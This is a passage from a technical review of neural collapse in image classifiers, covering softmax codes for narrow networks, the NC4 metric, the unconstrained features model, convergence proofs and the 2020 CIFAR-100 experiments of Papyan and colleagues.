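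With 100 classes and 64 features, one solution is to take any 100 of the 128 points at +1 and −1 on the 64 axes. Many other arrangements are equally good in the limit of zero temperature, but their losses differ at a positive temperature. By the theorem of Alcala and colleagues, the best of these arrangements at high temperatures consists of 28 triangles and 8 opposite pairs, and the best at low temperatures consists of one 30-class simplex and 35 opposite pairs.

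These arrangements separate the classes almost as well as the full simplex. The distance from each point to the convex hull of the others is 1.01 in the 100-class simplex and exactly 1 for every width from 50 to 98. The standard NC2 measure is nevertheless much higher for these arrangements. With 64 features, at most 64 axes can carry between-class variance, so the Frobenius distance cannot fall below 0.63, and the 28 triangles and 8 pairs are close to that limit. A high NC2 in a narrow network therefore does not imply poorly separated classes, and the distance to the convex hull is the better measure of separation.

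Jiang and colleagues tested the prediction on CIFAR-100 with only 10 features, well below the range that Alcala and colleagues solved. They trained a modified ResNet18 for 200 epochs at several temperatures and compared its weight vectors with a softmax code found by numerical optimisation. At small temperatures, the smallest distance to the convex hull approached the optimum, while NC1 and the misalignment between weights and class means approached zero. Small temperatures also gave the best test accuracy. DenseNet121 and ResNeXt50 behaved similarly at τ = 0.1. The NC1 values are not directly comparable with others because their formula for Σ_B does not subtract the global mean.

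The result depends on fixing the lengths. When Jiang and colleagues instead used ordinary weight decay, with two features and the first 30 classes of CIFAR-100, the class means had unequal lengths and uneven spacing. The weight vectors pointed in the same directions as the class means, but their lengths were not proportional to those of the class means. The unconstrained features model showed the same pattern, so the network's limited capacity was not the cause. A narrow CIFAR-100 network trained with a standard recipe should therefore not be expected to reach a softmax code.

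In a softmax code, unlike a simplex, some pairs of classes can be closer than others, so it matters which class is in which position. Jiang and colleagues illustrate this with four CIFAR-10 classes and two features. In all five training runs, cat and dog ended up next to each other. Forcing them to opposite sides gave a test accuracy of 89.95%, compared with 91.90% and 92.13% for the other two arrangements.

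Gao and colleagues trained CIFAR-100 networks with 256 features and with 64. A simplex ETF for 100 classes fits in 256 dimensions but not in 64. For the 64-feature networks, they therefore found an arrangement by minimising cross-entropy in the unconstrained features model, and fixed the classifier weights to it. Because they chose the weights in advance, these runs do not show which arrangement a narrow network would learn by itself.

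## NC4: measuring agreement with the nearest-class-mean rule

NC4 is the share of images on which the network's prediction differs from that of the nearest-class-mean rule, which picks the class whose training mean μ_c is closest to the image's feature h:

NC4 = share of images with argmax_c (w_cᵀh + b_c) ≠ argmin_c ‖h − μ_c‖,

where argmax and argmin return the class with the highest score and the class at the smallest distance.

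The nearest-class-mean rule is a linear classifier. The squared distance from a feature vector h to the class mean μ_c is ‖h‖² − 2μ_cᵀh + ‖μ_c‖², and ‖h‖² is the same for every class, so the nearest mean is the one with the highest value of μ_cᵀh − ‖μ_c‖²/2. NC4 therefore compares the network's learned linear classifier with a second one on the same features, which has weights μ_c and biases −‖μ_c‖²/2. Spread outside the span of the centred class means does not affect the nearest-class-mean rule, because it adds the same amount to all C squared distances.

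### Three quantities called NC4

Papyan and colleagues measure NC4 on test images, using class means computed from the training images. *The geometry of forgetting and plasticity in continual learning* (Li, Qi and colleagues, 2026) uses the same definition for networks that learn a sequence of tasks.

Studies that track collapse across the layers of a network use training images instead. *Neural Collapse in the Intermediate Hidden Layers of Classification Neural Networks* (Parker, Onal and colleagues, 2023) applies the nearest-class-mean rule to the features of each hidden layer and compares the predicted class with the output of the whole network. Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto also measure NC4 on the training set.

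In *Flat oceans*, Lanzillotta and Hofmann (2026) define NC4 as the error rate of the nearest-class-mean rule against the true labels, without using the network's own predictions. They measured it on small MNIST networks, not on CIFAR-100.

| Version | What the rule's choice is compared with | Images | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test NC4 | Network's prediction | Test | Papyan and colleagues |
| Training NC4 | Network's prediction | Training | Parker and colleagues |
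| Label-based NC4 | True label | Training | Lanzillotta and Hofmann |

Zhao and colleagues define NC4 as the share of test images on which the two rules agree, so their value approaches 1 under collapse. The test NC4 in the table is 1 minus their value.

On a given set of images, the label-based and network-based values differ by at most the network's error rate. Late in training, the error on the training images is close to zero, so the two values are nearly equal. Lanzillotta and Hofmann also took measurements at an early stage with up to 10% training error, where the values could differ by up to ten percentage points.

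The gap can be much larger on test images. The ResNet-110 that Barz and Denzler trained on CIFAR-100 misclassified 26.1% of the test images. If its test NC4 were zero, the nearest-class-mean rule would make the same 2,610 mistakes, and measuring the rule against the true labels instead of the network's predictions would give 0.261.

A small difference remains even on a fully fitted CIFAR-100 training set, because nine pairs of identical images have contradictory labels. The label-based value therefore cannot fall below 9/50,000, or 0.00018, whereas training NC4 can reach zero.

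### The chance level

If the two rules' predictions were independent, and one rule predicted each of the C classes equally often, they would agree on one image in C. Chance-level NC4 is therefore 1 − 1/C, which is 0.99 for 100 classes and 0.9 for 10. An untrained network should start near this level because its random last-layer weights are unrelated to the class means. NC4 can be lower if both rules happen to predict the same few classes more often than the rest.

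Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto report that NC4 in the last hidden layer fell from roughly 0.9 to below 0.001 on four datasets. Three have ten classes, and the fourth is CIFAR-100, where a value below 0.001 means that the network and the nearest-class-mean rule disagree on fewer than 50 of the 50,000 training images.

Label-based NC4 probably starts lower. The class means are computed from labelled images, so they carry some information about the classes even in an untrained network, and the nearest-class-mean rule should therefore do better than chance.

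### Exact collapse implies agreement

Papyan and colleagues prove that exact NC1 and NC2 imply NC3 and NC4, provided that the last layer is optimal for the features it receives. They start from a result of Webb and Lowe (1990). For fixed features, the weights and biases with the lowest mean-squared error are

W = (1/C) Mᵀ Σ_T†, b = (1/C)·1 − W μ_G,

where M is again the matrix of centred class means m_c and 1 is a vector of ones. Fisher's linear discriminant analysis, from 1936, has a similar form with Σ_W in place of Σ_T. The proof then takes five steps.

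1. Under exact NC1, Σ_W is zero, so Σ_T = Σ_B = (1/C) M Mᵀ. Substituting this gives W = Mᵀ(M Mᵀ)†, which equals M†.
2. Under exact NC2, M stretches space equally along C − 1 axes and not at all along the rest. Its pseudo-inverse is then a multiple of its transpose, M† = αMᵀ. If all the m_c have length r, α is (C − 1)/(C r²), or 0.99/r² for 100 classes.
3. Each weight vector is therefore w_c = αm_c, which is NC3.
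4. With the biases included, the score of class c is αm_cᵀ(h − μ_G) + 1/C.
5. The squared distance from h to μ_c is ‖h − μ_G‖² − 2m_cᵀ(h − μ_G) + r². Only the middle term depends on the class, so the class with the highest score is always the one with the nearest mean. This is NC4.

A feature equal to its class mean gets a score of 1 for its own class and 0 for every other class, which is the one-hot target.

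Steps 4 and 5 hold for any vector h, not only for training features. So if the training features have collapsed exactly, the two rules agree on any image, including test images that both misclassify.

For cross-entropy, Papyan and colleagues build on Soudry and colleagues (2018), who showed that when a linear classifier can separate fixed features, gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss turns the weights towards the max-margin classifier. This classifier has the smallest total squared weight, Σ_c ‖w_c‖², among those that score the correct class at least 1 higher than every other class on every training image. If NC1 and NC2 hold exactly, the max-margin classifier also satisfies NC3 and NC4. In the proof, the classifier has no biases and the features are measured from their global mean.

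Both theorems describe an end state in which the features no longer change. They give no bound on NC4 for a network whose NC1 and NC2 are small but not zero.

### Agreement does not imply collapse

A training NC4 of zero does not imply NC1 or NC2. A network with zero training error gives every training image its true label, so its training NC4 equals the training error of the nearest-class-mean rule. That error is zero if every feature is closer to its own class mean than to any other, even if the means have unequal lengths and uneven angles and the features are widely spread.

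Suppose three classes, A, B and C, have their means at (6, 0), (−3, 2) and (−3, −2) in the plane, so the global mean is (0, 0). Each class has four training features, at the corners of a square with side 2 around its mean. Every feature is about 1.4 from its own class mean and about 3.2 or more from the other two means, so the nearest-class-mean rule labels all 12 correctly.

The formula of Webb and Lowe gives the least-squares classifier for these features. It assigns a point (x, y) to class A if x is greater than 1.15 times |y|. Otherwise it chooses B for positive y and C for negative y. It also labels all 12 features correctly, so training NC4 is zero, although none of the other three properties holds:

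| Quantity | Example | Exact collapse |
|---|---|---|
| NC1, Tr(Σ_W Σ_B†)/C | 0.14 | 0 |
| Lengths of the centred means | 6.0, 3.6, 3.6 | all equal |
| Cosines between the centred means | −0.83, −0.83, 0.38 | −0.5 for each pair |
| NC2, Frobenius distance | 0.63 | 0 |
| NC3, distance between W and Mᵀ, each scaled to norm 1 | 0.72 | 0 |
| Training NC4 | 0 | 0 |

The Frobenius distance is close to 0.77, the worst possible value for three classes. Class B's weight vector is 40° from its class mean.

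The two classifiers still have different boundaries, and a new image's feature can fall between them. A test image with its feature at (1, 0.5) is 5.0 from the mean of A and 4.3 from the mean of B. The nearest-class-mean rule assigns the image to B, but the least-squares classifier assigns it to A. This image would count as a disagreement in test NC4, which could not happen under exact collapse.

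With 100 classes, NC4 can reach zero even earlier relative to NC1. Suppose the features are the idealised ones from the earlier NC1 example, with normally distributed noise. When NC1 is 1, the midpoint between two class means is about seven standard deviations from either mean, so the nearest-class-mean rule would almost certainly classify all 50,000 training images correctly. Even when NC1 is 2.7, the rule would misclassify only about one image in 1,000. These figures are original calculations, and real features are less regular, but they show that NC1 can fall a thousandfold after NC4 on the training set has reached zero.

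### Is NC4 redundant?

Zhao and colleagues found that their networks satisfied NC4 whenever training accuracy approached 100%, whether or not NC1, NC2 and NC3 showed collapse. NC4 was also largely uncorrelated with the other three metrics across optimisers and learning rates. They therefore left it out of their main analysis, which compares optimisers.

The evidence comes from ResNet9 and VGG9 networks trained on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, but not CIFAR-100. Zhao and colleagues analysed the roughly 2,500 of 3,888 training runs that reached at least 99% training accuracy.

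A network can have zero training error and a high NC4, so the finding is not true by definition. Suppose one class has features at (−1, 1) and (11, 1), and another has features at (1, −1) and (−11, −1). The horizontal axis separates the classes perfectly. But the class means are (5, 1) and (−5, −1), and the features at (−1, 1) and (1, −1) are each closer to the wrong mean, so training NC4 is 0.5. The runs of Zhao and colleagues suggest that classes are rarely stretched like this in trained networks.

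The lack of correlation is weaker evidence. If NC4 is close to its ideal value in nearly all the selected runs, it varies little, and small random differences can hide any relation to the other metrics.

It is also uncertain whether the finding extends to CIFAR-100. Zhao and colleagues define NC4 on test images, and test NC4 cannot exceed the sum of the test errors of the network and the nearest-class-mean rule. On MNIST, Papyan and colleagues' three networks misclassified less than 0.5% of the test images. If the nearest-class-mean rule is about as accurate, test NC4 must be below 0.01 regardless of the geometry of the features. ResNet-110 has a test error of 26.1% on CIFAR-100, so under the same assumption test NC4 could be as high as 0.52. Test NC4 could therefore distinguish between CIFAR-100 networks even if it is nearly constant on easier datasets.

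Two other recent studies, Rupa and *Comparing Classification and Feature Learning by Analyzing Their Loss Functions* (2026), also omit NC4 and report only NC1 to NC3. *A Closed Form Depth-Width Law for Neural Collapse in Deep Linear Networks* (2026) derives NC1 to NC3 from the labels and the inner products between training features, plus a regularisation parameter for NC3. Measuring NC4 on test images also requires the inner products between test and training features.

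### What NC4 adds on test images and in earlier layers

Last-layer NC4 measured on training images provides little information about a network that already fits its training set. NC4 measured on test images is more informative because it compares the network's decision boundaries with those of the nearest-class-mean rule in the regions where new images fall. Papyan and colleagues found that test NC4 also tends towards zero during training.

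A low test NC4 does not mean that the network is accurate, since the network's own classifier and the nearest-class-mean rule can make the same mistakes. NC4 is most useful alongside the test accuracy of both. For a network with 26.1% test error and a test NC4 of 0.05, the accuracy of the nearest-class-mean rule could be anywhere between 68.9% and 78.9%, so the rule could be more or less accurate than the network's own classifier.

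With 10,000 test images, an NC4 of 0.05 has a standard error of about 0.002, so a difference of a few tenths of a percentage point between two networks may be due to chance. The 891 CIFAR-100 test images with near-copies in the training set probably lower NC4. If the two rules never disagreed on those images, an overall NC4 of 0.05 would correspond to 0.055 on the rest.

Even training NC4 is informative in earlier layers, because a network can classify every training image correctly while the nearest-class-mean rule still fails on the features of its first few layers. Parker and colleagues therefore interpret a layer's NC4 as a measure of how much of the network's classification ability is already present there. They leave out NC3, which they consider uninformative in intermediate layers. They found that NC4 reached zero only in the final layers on CIFAR-100, but in earlier layers on MNIST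 and SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs. They leave open whether NC4 can be interpreted the same way on held-out images.

An early layer can have a high NC4 value and still contain the information needed to separate the classes. In the example with two stretched classes, the nearest-class-mean rule misclassifies half of the features, yet a straight line separates the two classes completely.

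## Why training is expected to lower the metrics

Researchers expect training to lower NC1, NC2 and NC4, even though cross-entropy and mean-squared error depend only on the scores and have no term for the spread of the features or the angles between class means. They expect this because, in a simplified model of training, the penalised loss is lowest only at full collapse. Proofs since 2024 extend parts of this result to whole networks, but under conditions that standard CIFAR-100 training does not meet.

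### The unconstrained features model

The model leaves out every layer before the last and treats the features as free variables that training can move directly. With n images per class and N = Cn images in total, Zhou and colleagues minimise

(1/N) Σ loss(W h_ic + b, c) + (λ_W/2)‖W‖² + (λ_H/2)‖H‖² + (λ_b/2)‖b‖²

over W, b and H, the matrix whose columns are all N features. Each ‖·‖² is a sum of squared entries, and the λs set the strength of the penalties. On CIFAR-100 with p = 512, H has 25.6 million entries. The formula contains the images' labels but not the images.

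Zhou and colleagues justify the free features by pointing out that large networks can approximate any continuous function. Real training penalises weights rather than features, but they argue that this weight decay also limits the length of the features, because longer features generally require larger weights in earlier layers. Without any penalty, the features and W would grow indefinitely under cross-entropy.

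An experiment by Rupa on ten-class data supports this substitution. Rupa multiplied a network's features by 0.3 or by 3 and resumed training with mean-squared error and weight decay. The features' average length returned to the same value both times. Mean-squared error alone would not require this, since W could compensate for any feature length.

In this model, a low NC1 follows almost automatically. If W and b are fixed and the loss is convex, as cross-entropy is, each feature has exactly one best position, which depends only on its class, so all 500 otter images share the same best feature. In a real network, the 500 images pass through the same layers, so a weight change that improves one feature can worsen another. The model leaves out this conflict, which is the main reason to doubt that it describes real training.

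### The global optimum

Zhou and colleagues prove that full collapse is the only global optimum if the classes are balanced, C < p, and the loss has a "contrastive property" that cross-entropy satisfies. At the optimum:

- every image of a class has the same feature (NC1);
- the weight vectors and the class means each form a simplex ETF (NC2);
- each feature is √(λ_W/(λ_H n)) times the weight vector of its class (NC3).

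NC4 then follows, because the class means have equal lengths, each weight vector points along its own class mean, and the optimal biases are all equal. The proof bounds the penalised loss from below and shows that only a collapsed solution reaches the bound:

1. Let m be the average margin, meaning the average amount by which the correct score exceeds the wrong ones. The cross-entropy loss is at least log(1 + (C−1)e^(−m)), with equality only if all the wrong scores are equal. This lower bound is the contrastive property. With 100 classes, if a third of the margins are 3, a third are 5 and a third are 7, instead of all being 5, the loss rises from 0.51 to 1.06.
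2. Take one image from each class and put their scores, without the biases, in a C × C matrix Z. This group's share of the penalties on W and H is at least √(λ_Wλ_H/n) times the sum of the singular values of Z.
3. The two bounds together have a unique minimum, at some margin m*. The loss reaches it only if every such group has Z = m*(I − (1/C)·11ᵀ), which has the pattern of inner products of a simplex ETF.
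4. Since all groups have the same scores, the condition that the gradient is zero forces images of the same class to have the same feature. It also aligns the features with the weight vectors.

*An Unconstrained Layer-Peeled Perspective on Neural Collapse* (2021) obtains a similar bound for cross-entropy by applying Jensen's inequality twice, first over the wrong classes and then over the images.

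Unless the penalties are too strong, they affect the size of the optimal features but not their arrangement. For CIFAR-100, the bound implies that the wrong classes have a total probability of 99·√(500λ_Wλ_H) at the optimum. If λ_Wλ_H is 5 × 10⁻¹², that probability is 0.005 and the margin is 9.9. If λ_Wλ_H is 2 × 10⁻⁷ or more, all features and weights are zero at the optimum, so the class means are not separate. These figures are original calculations using the model's λ_H, which is not the weight decay setting of a real network.

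### No bad local minima

A collapsed optimum would do little to explain why the metrics fall if training usually stopped elsewhere. The class scores depend on products of weights and features, so the objective is not convex and could have other local minima.

A toy version has one weight w, one feature h and the objective ½(wh − 1)² + 0.05(w² + h²). The objective has global minima at w = h ≈ 0.95 and w = h ≈ −0.95. The gradient is also zero at the origin, but this point is a strict saddle, meaning that the objective curves downwards in at least one direction. Here, it does so when w and h increase together.

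Zhou and colleagues show that if p > C and the loss is convex, every point with zero gradient in the full model is likewise either a global minimum or a strict saddle. Gradient descent from a random start almost surely does not converge to a strict saddle, so in the model it should reach a collapsed solution. It can still spend a long time near a saddle, and the theorem does not limit that time.

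The result covers cross-entropy and label smoothing, which moves a little of the target probability to the wrong classes. For focal loss, which gives less weight to images the network already classifies confidently, the proof holds only where the correct class has a probability of at least 0.21. *On the Optimization Landscape of Neural Collapse under MSE Loss* (2022) analyzes mean-squared error.

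### The central path

Han, Papyan and Donoho (2021), in *Neural Collapse Under MSE Loss*, study how training approaches collapse under mean-squared error. For any set of features, the formula of Webb and Lowe gives the best linear classifier, W_LS. This allows them to split the loss into three parts. Without weight decay, and with M again the matrix of centred class means, they are:

- ½ Tr(W_LS Σ_W W_LSᵀ), the within-class spread that reaches the scores;
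- (1/2C)‖W_LS M − (I − (1/C)·11ᵀ)‖², the distance between the class means' scores and their targets;
- the extra loss that arises because the network's W differs from W_LS.

They measured these parts for VGG, ResNet and DenseNet networks on five ten-class datasets, including CIFAR-10. The extra loss became negligible early in training, and the part for the class means fell fastest. This suggests that the networks first spread out their class means and then gathered the features around them. ResNet and DenseNet were partial exceptions on STL-10, a dataset of larger images.

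Han and colleagues did not take these measurements on CIFAR-100. With more than ten classes, mean-squared error needs extra rescaling to match the accuracy of cross-entropy, and they left the rescaled loss for later work.

The central path is the set of states in which W equals W_LS. To derive the motion along it, Han and colleagues again treat the features as free variables. They also assume infinitely small steps, no weight decay and a global mean of zero, and they continually rescale the features so that Σ_W stays equal to the identity matrix. This keeps the spread within classes constant, so collapse appears as the class means moving ever further apart.

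The matrix Σ_W^(−1/2) M has C − 1 non-zero singular values ω_j, which measure the ratio of signal to noise along each axis. They follow

c₁ log ω_j + c₂ω_j² + c₃ω_j⁴ = a_j + t,

where t is time, c₁, c₂ and c₃ are positive constants, and a_j depends on the starting value. The fourth power eventually dominates, so every ω_j grows like t^(1/4) and the ratio of the largest to the smallest approaches 1. The growth gives NC1, and the equal sizes give NC2.

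For the rescaled features, NC1 equals Σ 1/ω_j². Late in training it therefore falls in proportion to 1/√t, so reducing it tenfold requires training for 100 times as long.

The equation also implies that smaller ω_j always grow faster in percentage terms than larger ones. The ratio of the largest to the smallest therefore shrinks from the start, so in this idealised setting the rescaled class means become steadily more regular. The time t does not convert directly into epochs.

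Tirer and colleagues prove that a measure of NC1 strictly decreases along the central path until it reaches zero. If NC1 rises during a real run, the cause must be something their model leaves out, such as the random choice of batches.

### Proofs for whole networks

Jacot, Súkeník and colleagues (2024), in *Wide Neural Networks Trained with Weight Decay Provably Exhibit Neural Collapse*, gave the first proof of NC1 for a deep network in which gradient descent trains every layer. It requires:

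- mean-squared error with weight decay, and small steps computed on the whole training set;
- at least two linear layers at the end, with no activation function between them;
- a first layer at least as wide as the number of training images, which is 50,000 on CIFAR-100, and widths that never increase from the second layer on;
- a smooth activation function whose slope stays above a positive minimum, which excludes the common ReLU function;
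- a suitable initialisation.

The proof divides training into two phases. In the first, the error falls exponentially until the scores nearly match their targets. Any large spread that remains within a class must then lie in directions that the last layer maps to zero. Xu and Liu found that spread in such directions grew on ImageNet. In the second, slower phase, weight decay balances neighbouring linear layers, so that W_(ℓ+1)ᵀW_(ℓ+1) ≈ W_ℓW_ℓᵀ. The second-to-last layer then produces almost no output in those directions, and the remaining spread disappears.

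The second phase takes on the order of 1/(ηλ) steps, where η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay. With η = 0.01 and λ = 0.0005, that is 200,000 steps, more than the 137,000 in a 350-epoch CIFAR-100 run. Momentum of 0.9 would reduce it to about 20,000. The theorem requires a much smaller learning rate, so these figures only indicate the scale.

Proving NC2 and NC3 requires more linear layers. The last layer's condition number, the ratio of its largest to its smallest non-zero singular value, should approach 1. If the product of all the linear layers has a condition number of 100, balanced layers each have a condition number of 10 when there are two layers and about 2.5 when there are five. Jacot and colleagues prove that the product's condition number stays bounded near a global optimum, and give a related result for networks that remain stable at large learning rates. In their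 experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, adding linear layers improved NC2 in the last layer but had little effect on NC1. A standard ResNet has only one linear layer at the end, so the theorem does not cover it.

In *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers*, Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2025) cover architectures closer to those in use, trained with either cross-entropy or mean-squared error. They prove that the global optima of these networks approach those of an unconstrained features model as the number of blocks L grows. The distance shrinks roughly as 1/√L, so quadrupling the number of blocks roughly halves it.

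Their argument also explains when free features are a reasonable assumption. Each residual block adds a small change to its input. L blocks can multiply a number by e^a if each adds about a/L times its input, and their squared weights then add up to about a²/L. For a = 2, this total is 0.4 with 10 blocks and 0.04 with 100. A very deep network can therefore move each image's feature almost anywhere with little increase in the weight decay penalty, so only the penalty on the last layer still matters.

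This works for blocks with one linear layer. With two, the corresponding total does not shrink with depth, and the theorem holds only if the weight decay in all layers except the last decreases as the network gets deeper. Súkeník and colleagues describe a dataset on which constant weight decay prevents collapse. ResNet18's blocks have two convolutional layers each, and standard recipes use constant weight decay, so this limitation applies to standard ResNet18 training. The proof also requires every training image to be distinct, but CIFAR-100 has nine pairs of identical images with different labels.

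In experiments with networks of 2 to 34 blocks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a set of film reviews, the deeper networks came closer to collapse after 5,000 epochs. The theorem concerns only the optimum and does not show that training reaches it. Both this theorem and that of Jacot and colleagues assume that the penalty is added to the loss, as in coupled weight decay, so neither applies directly to AdamW.

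### Epochs, difficult images and test images

No theorem predicts how many epochs a standard CIFAR-100 network needs to reach neural collapse, and zero training error is a poor guide to when it will. Rupa trained a network on ten-class data with cross-entropy and Adam. It classified every training image correctly from epoch 10, but its Tr(Σ_W)/Tr(Σ_B) was still above 0.076 after 600 epochs. On CIFAR-100, Zhou and colleagues found that some metrics were still falling after 800 epochs.

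The unconstrained features model leaves out the images, so it treats a clear photograph of an otter and a mislabelled one identically and cannot explain why a difficult image might delay collapse. The proofs for whole networks do include the images, but they do not estimate how much longer the features of an unusual photograph take to converge to their class mean. Han and colleagues suspect that the larger images of STL-10 made optimisation harder and slowed collapse, but their equations do not include this effect.

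The model is equally uninformative about test images. Shuffling the CIFAR-100 training labels while keeping 500 images per class would not change the model's objective or its collapsed optimum, but a network trained on the shuffled labels should classify only about 1% of the test images correctly.

*Neural Collapse beyond the Unconstrained Features Model* (Wu and Mondelli, 2025) proves that, in a three-layer network whose first two layers are extremely wide, a small training loss and a small gradient together imply approximate NC1. It also proves that training by gradient flow on mean-squared error reaches such a state. If the classes are well separated in the data, the test loss vanishes as well. CIFAR-100 is unlikely to meet that condition, given that ResNet-110 misclassifies about a quarter of its test images.

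## The 2020 runs: three networks, cross-entropy loss and 350 epochs

Papyan and colleagues first described neural collapse in experiments that included three networks trained on CIFAR-100. They report that NC1, NC2 and NC4 all fall during training and keep falling after a network has fitted its training images. Test accuracy changed less consistently. Between the start of the terminal phase and the last epoch, it rose by 0.82 percentage points in one network, barely changed in another and fell by 0.63 points in the third.

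### Networks and recipe

The networks were VGG13, a plain stack of layers; ResNet50, which adds shortcuts that carry each block's input past the block; and DenseNet250, which passes each layer's output to all later layers in the same block. Papyan and colleagues chose the depths by trial and error in preliminary runs, so that harder datasets got deeper networks. They also removed dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. In VGG13 they replaced it with batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's values using the statistics of the current batch.

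All the runs minimised cross-entropy by SGD with momentum 0.9. The only preprocessing was to subtract the mean from each pixel and divide by its standard deviation. The software was PyTorch, whose SGD applies weight decay in the coupled form. The other settings depended on the dataset:

| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networks | VGG13, ResNet18, DenseNet40 | VGG13, ResNet50, DenseNet250 | VGG19, ResNet152, DenseNet201 |
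| Training images per class | 5,000 | 500 | 600 |
| Epochs | 350 | 350 | 300 |
| Batch size | 128 | 128 | 256 |
| Weight decay | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 0.0001 |
| Tenfold cuts in learning rate | after 1/3 and 2/3 of the epochs | after 1/3 and 2/3 of the epochs | after 1/2 and 3/4 of the epochs |
| Learning rates tried | 25, from 0.0001 to 0.25 | 25, from 0.0001 to 0.25 | 10, from 0.01 to 0.25 |
| Training accuracy at the start of the terminal phase | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.6% |

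VGG13 is the only network with the same depth and training recipe on both CIFAR datasets, so it gives the cleanest comparison between them. The depths of ResNet and DenseNet change with the dataset. Almost every setting is different on ImageNet.

### Selecting one run in 25

For each network, Papyan and colleagues trained one model at each of the 25 learning rates and kept the one with the lowest test error in the last epoch. That makes 75 models on CIFAR-100, of which the article shows three.

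The learning rate also determines how strongly weight decay acts. Without any gradient from the loss, coupled weight decay of 0.0005 with momentum 0.9 would shrink a weight by about 92% over the 350 epochs if the initial learning rate were 0.01, but by only 2.5% if it were 0.0001. These percentages are original calculations from the published schedule. Weight decay therefore had almost no effect on the models trained at the lowest rates. The theory of neural collapse relies on such a penalty, so those models might have collapsed much less.

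Selecting models by test error probably favours collapsed ones, but not reliably. *Neural (Tangent Kernel) Collapse* (2023) describes VGG, ResNet20 and DenseNet40 networks trained on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10 with various learning rates and initialisations. Most of the networks with high test performance collapsed, but some with comparable performance did not, although their training error was also close to zero. The three published CIFAR-100 models therefore don't show how many of the other 72 collapsed.

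The selection also inflates the final test accuracy. If five of the learning rates are equally good and chance alone spreads their final accuracies with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points, the best of the five will be about 0.35 points above their average. Accuracy at the start of the terminal phase is inflated less, because the selection did not use it. Any gain from that point to the end of training is therefore likely to be somewhat larger than in a typical run.

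### The curves over 350 epochs

Papyan and colleagues saved each network at certain epochs, passed the training images through each saved copy and computed the class means and covariances. They plotted the results against the epoch, with a vertical line marking the start of the terminal phase. The article does not tabulate the curves' values, and its text describes their direction rather than their height at particular epochs. The measurements are in the Stanford Digital Repository.

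| Quantity | Images | Reported course |
|---|---|---|
| NC1, on a logarithmic axis | Training | Falls, and continues to fall well into the terminal phase |
| Variation in the lengths of the centred class means | Training | Falls |
| Standard deviation of the cosines between class means | Training | Approaches zero |
| Average distance of the cosines from −1/(C−1) | Training | Approaches zero |
| NC4 | Test | Tends to zero |

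The lengths and angles of the classifier's weight vectors changed in the same way as those of the class means. The squared distance between the two sets of vectors, which measures NC3, also fell.

The epochs on the horizontal axis represent very different amounts of training. The sum of the learning rate over all steps is a rough measure of how far the weights can move. By this measure, the first 117 epochs account for 90% of the run, the next 117 or so for 9%, and the epochs after the second learning-rate cut for 0.9%. A curve may therefore be flat at epoch 350 because the steps have become tiny rather than because the metric has reached its limit.

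The learning-rate cuts also make the middle of the curves harder to interpret. Shorter steps reduce the noise from small batches, which can lower both the training error and the spread of the features at once. If a network enters the terminal phase soon after a cut, a bend in its NC1 curve could come from the cut or from the new phase. All 75 CIFAR-100 models had their cuts at the same epochs, so the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

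At the start of the terminal phase, a network still misclassifies at most 50 of the 50,000 CIFAR-100 training images. Almost all the later change in the training metrics therefore happens without any change in its predictions on the training set. Papyan and colleagues argue that these changes explain the standard but seemingly counterintuitive practice of continuing to train after the error has reached zero.

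### NC1 and NC2 compared across datasets

The final value of NC1 varied widely between datasets. From the plotted VGG curves, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization*, estimate it at around 10⁻⁴ for MNIST and above 1 for ImageNet. They conclude that the features stop collapsing as the task gets harder. Papyan and colleagues arranged the datasets roughly by difficulty, with CIFAR-100 fifth of the seven, after CIFAR-10 and before STL-10 and ImageNet.

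Part of this gap comes from the formula, which gives higher values for more classes even at the same relative noise. For the idealised features in the earlier worked example, ImageNet's 1,000 classes alone would make its NC1 about 120 times as high as MNIST's. The two readings differ by a factor of 10,000, which leaves a factor of at least 80 or so for a real difference in relative spread. Similarly, VGG13's curve could be 12 times as high for CIFAR-100 as for CIFAR-10 without any difference in relative noise.

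An NC1 of 1 also implies wider separation between classes, relative to the spread within each class, with 1,000 classes than with 100. For the idealised features, the midpoint between two class means would be about 22 standard deviations from either mean with 1,000 classes, compared with 7 with 100.

Zhu and colleagues also compare the typical distance of a feature from its class mean with the length of that mean, a measure that does not depend on the number of classes in this way. They report a ratio of about 0.33 on ImageNet, which agrees with earlier work by Cui and colleagues, and 0.00075 for a ResNet-18 they trained on MNIST. The difference between easy and hard datasets is therefore real, even if the NC1 curves exaggerate it. Zhu and colleagues give no such ratio for CIFAR-100.

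The NC2 curves are easier to compare across datasets because they show averages and standard deviations over pairs of classes, which, unlike the Frobenius distance, do not grow with the number of pairs. But they still have to be compared with the values for random directions. For the 2,048 features of a standard ResNet50, these are 0.022 for the standard deviation and 0.018 for the average distance. On a linear axis that also covers the much larger values of an early epoch, 0.02 and 0.002 are hard to tell apart.

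### NC4 on test images

Papyan and colleagues report that NC4, which they measured on test images, tends to zero during training. A low NC4 is more informative about the network's decision boundaries on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, because NC4 cannot exceed the combined test errors of the network and the nearest-class-mean rule, and this limit is higher on CIFAR-100. The final test errors on CIFAR-100 were 36.2% for VGG13, 33.8% for ResNet50 and 23.4% for DenseNet250. If the nearest-class-mean rule were about as accurate as each network, NC4 could be as high as 0.72, 0.68 and 0.47, compared with 0.23, 0.21 and 0.18 on CIFAR-10.

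NC4 can be low even if the test features have not collapsed. VGG13 misclassified 3,615 of the 10,000 test images. If its NC4 is close to zero, nearly all of these images have features closer to the mean of a wrong class than to that of their own.

### Test accuracy during the terminal phase

Papyan and colleagues compare test accuracy when training error first reaches zero with test accuracy at the last epoch. CIFAR-100 contains nine pairs of identical images with contradictory labels, so training error can't reach exactly zero, and "zero error" there presumably means the 99.9% threshold.

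| Dataset and network | Accuracy at zero error | Accuracy at last epoch | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG13 | 87.85% | 88.65% | +0.80 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 88.72% | 89.44% | +0.72 |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet40 | 91.14% | 91.19% | +0.05 |
| CIFAR-100, VGG13 | 63.03% | 63.85% | +0.82 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet50 | 66.19% | 66.21% | +0.02 |
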